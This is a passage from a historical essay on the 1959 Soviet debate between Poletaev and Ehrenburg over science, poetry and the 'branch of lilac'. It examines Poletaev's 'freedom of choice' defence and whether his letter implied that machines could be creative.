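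The quarrel continued without needing more articles from Poletaev or Ehrenburg. It spread to the Italian communist press, and Ehrenburg took part in public debates at a Moscow music institute and a factory club. Poletaev's son estimated that it took five or six years to die down.

### Freedom of choice

Looking back, Poletaev thought that neither he nor anyone else had known what the argument was about. There had been more passion than sense in it, and nobody had tried to understand the other side. He did remember defending what he called "freedom of choice". In his view, a sane adult should be free to pursue his chosen occupation as he likes, as long as he does not get in other people's way, and nobody should tell him that he is a worse person because he is a carpenter or an engineer and not a poet. Poletaev compared this to hunting, where some go after birds, some after furs, and others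 would rather fish, and it does no harm if they never meet. He thought the trouble starts when a bad poet tells a hard-working engineer that he is uncultured.

The principle is attractive, but it is hard to find in what Poletaev published. If the age demands the whole person "without remainder", Yuri has no more choice than Nina gave him. Poletaev's sentence is even rather close to the old exhortations to sacrifice that Costanzo mentions, while Ehrenburg, with his concern for free time, departed from them on this point. Poletaev also did not keep to the principle when he sorted his colleagues into capable people and idlers according to which side they took.

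However, Poletaev did call the letter a defense of Yuri, and his son writes that he had lived by freedom of choice long before he put it into words. When people urged him to join the Party, he would answer gravely that he wasn't ready because he was not yet certain that the electromagnetic field was material. Freedom of choice may well have been his motive in 1959, though he gave his readers a different argument.

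### Whose lilac?

Ratner remembered the debate as a quarrel over a branch of lilac. In his account, Poletaev took the question to an extreme. He asked whether anyone needed to drag lilac into space, as some rather untalented writers wanted, if physics could do everything. Ehrenburg answered that people should take the lilac along, or the physicists might remain soulless robots.

According to Voloshinov and Ignatova, the branch of lilac came from a reader, E. Popova, rather than from either man. Popova wrote that people in space would still struggle, suffer and love, and that "man will need a branch of lilac in space too". Newspapers and magazines then repeated the phrase for years. The idea was not entirely new, as young communists in the 1930s had argued about whether a member of their league needed a branch of bird cherry.

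Ratner first met Poletaev in 1961 or 1962, so he was probably repeating what people said about the debate rather than something he had seen. Still, he was right about the tone. Poletaev kept his draft and the printed letter in a folder labeled "Geranium in Space", so he evidently knew about the lilac and thought it was funny. Feinberg disliked the branch for the opposite reason. In 1965 he wrote that reducing poetry to a sprig of lilac was sad and frightening, because decoration was not why art had existed for five thousand years.

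### Creative science and creative machines

The claim that an engineer may live without poetry is different from the claims that scientific work is itself creative and that a machine could do creative work. Poletaev was already known for *Signal* and wrote about the "creativity of reason", so readers could easily confuse these claims and take his letter as a prediction that machines would take over from artists.

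In the letter, Poletaev clearly claimed that scientific work is creative. He also defended the engineer who lives without poetry. The reason he gave in print was that the age left no time for it, and he appealed to choice only later. The long extract that Voloshinov and Ignatova quote does not mention creative machines.

Poletaev's defense of Yuri has no bearing on what machines can do, because whether Yuri may skip the concert is a question about how people should treat one another. A person can also care deeply about poetry and still expect machines to think one day, as Kolmogorov did.

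The creativity of science seems more relevant. Computers were already doing some of the work of science in 1959, but they might have been doing only the uncreative part. Lyapunov had taken this view in 1954, in his remarks on Michelson's experiment, and saw the creativity of science as a reason to doubt what machines could do. Whether or not he was right about machines, his position was consistent, so the creativity of science does not imply that computers were creating.

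Poletaev credited creativity to reason rather than feeling, but this does not settle whether he thought a machine could be creative. A reader who equates reasoning with following rules might conclude that a machine could. In the letter, however, Poletaev called reason "bold and merciless", and "bold" does not naturally describe an algorithm.

None of the debaters whom Voloshinov and Ignatova quote expected machines to replace artists, though the idea may appear in some of the many other letters. In January 1960 the poet Pavel Antokolsky asked why scientists, with their logarithm tables and electronics, were in the front line of the fight for a better future and poets were not. He consoled himself that Beethoven's Ninth Symphony was mightier than a space rocket. That June, *Literaturnaya Gazeta* opened its own discussion with questions about how science affects literature, how writers should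 deal with new discoveries, and whether art was lagging behind. The critic Kornely Zelinsky warned against a mere "push-button civilization". These writers feared that the public would lose interest in them, or that people without art would become like machines.

The writer Daniil Danin came closest to the question of creative machines. In a 1961 collection on science in literature, he wrote that people read about cybernetics because they were excited by how far it could go, not because they wanted automation at home. In 1963 about three hundred scholars, scientists and writers, including Kolmogorov and Feinberg, met in Leningrad to study artistic creation with the methods of several sciences.

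To argue from the creativity of science to the creativity of machines, Poletaev would also have had to assume that people can write rules for the creative part of the work, or that a machine can learn it from examples. He came near to this in 1961, when he proposed research on turning the posing of problems into algorithms. Even if that research had produced a machine that was creative in science, it would not have shown that a machine could write something to rival Bach or Blok.
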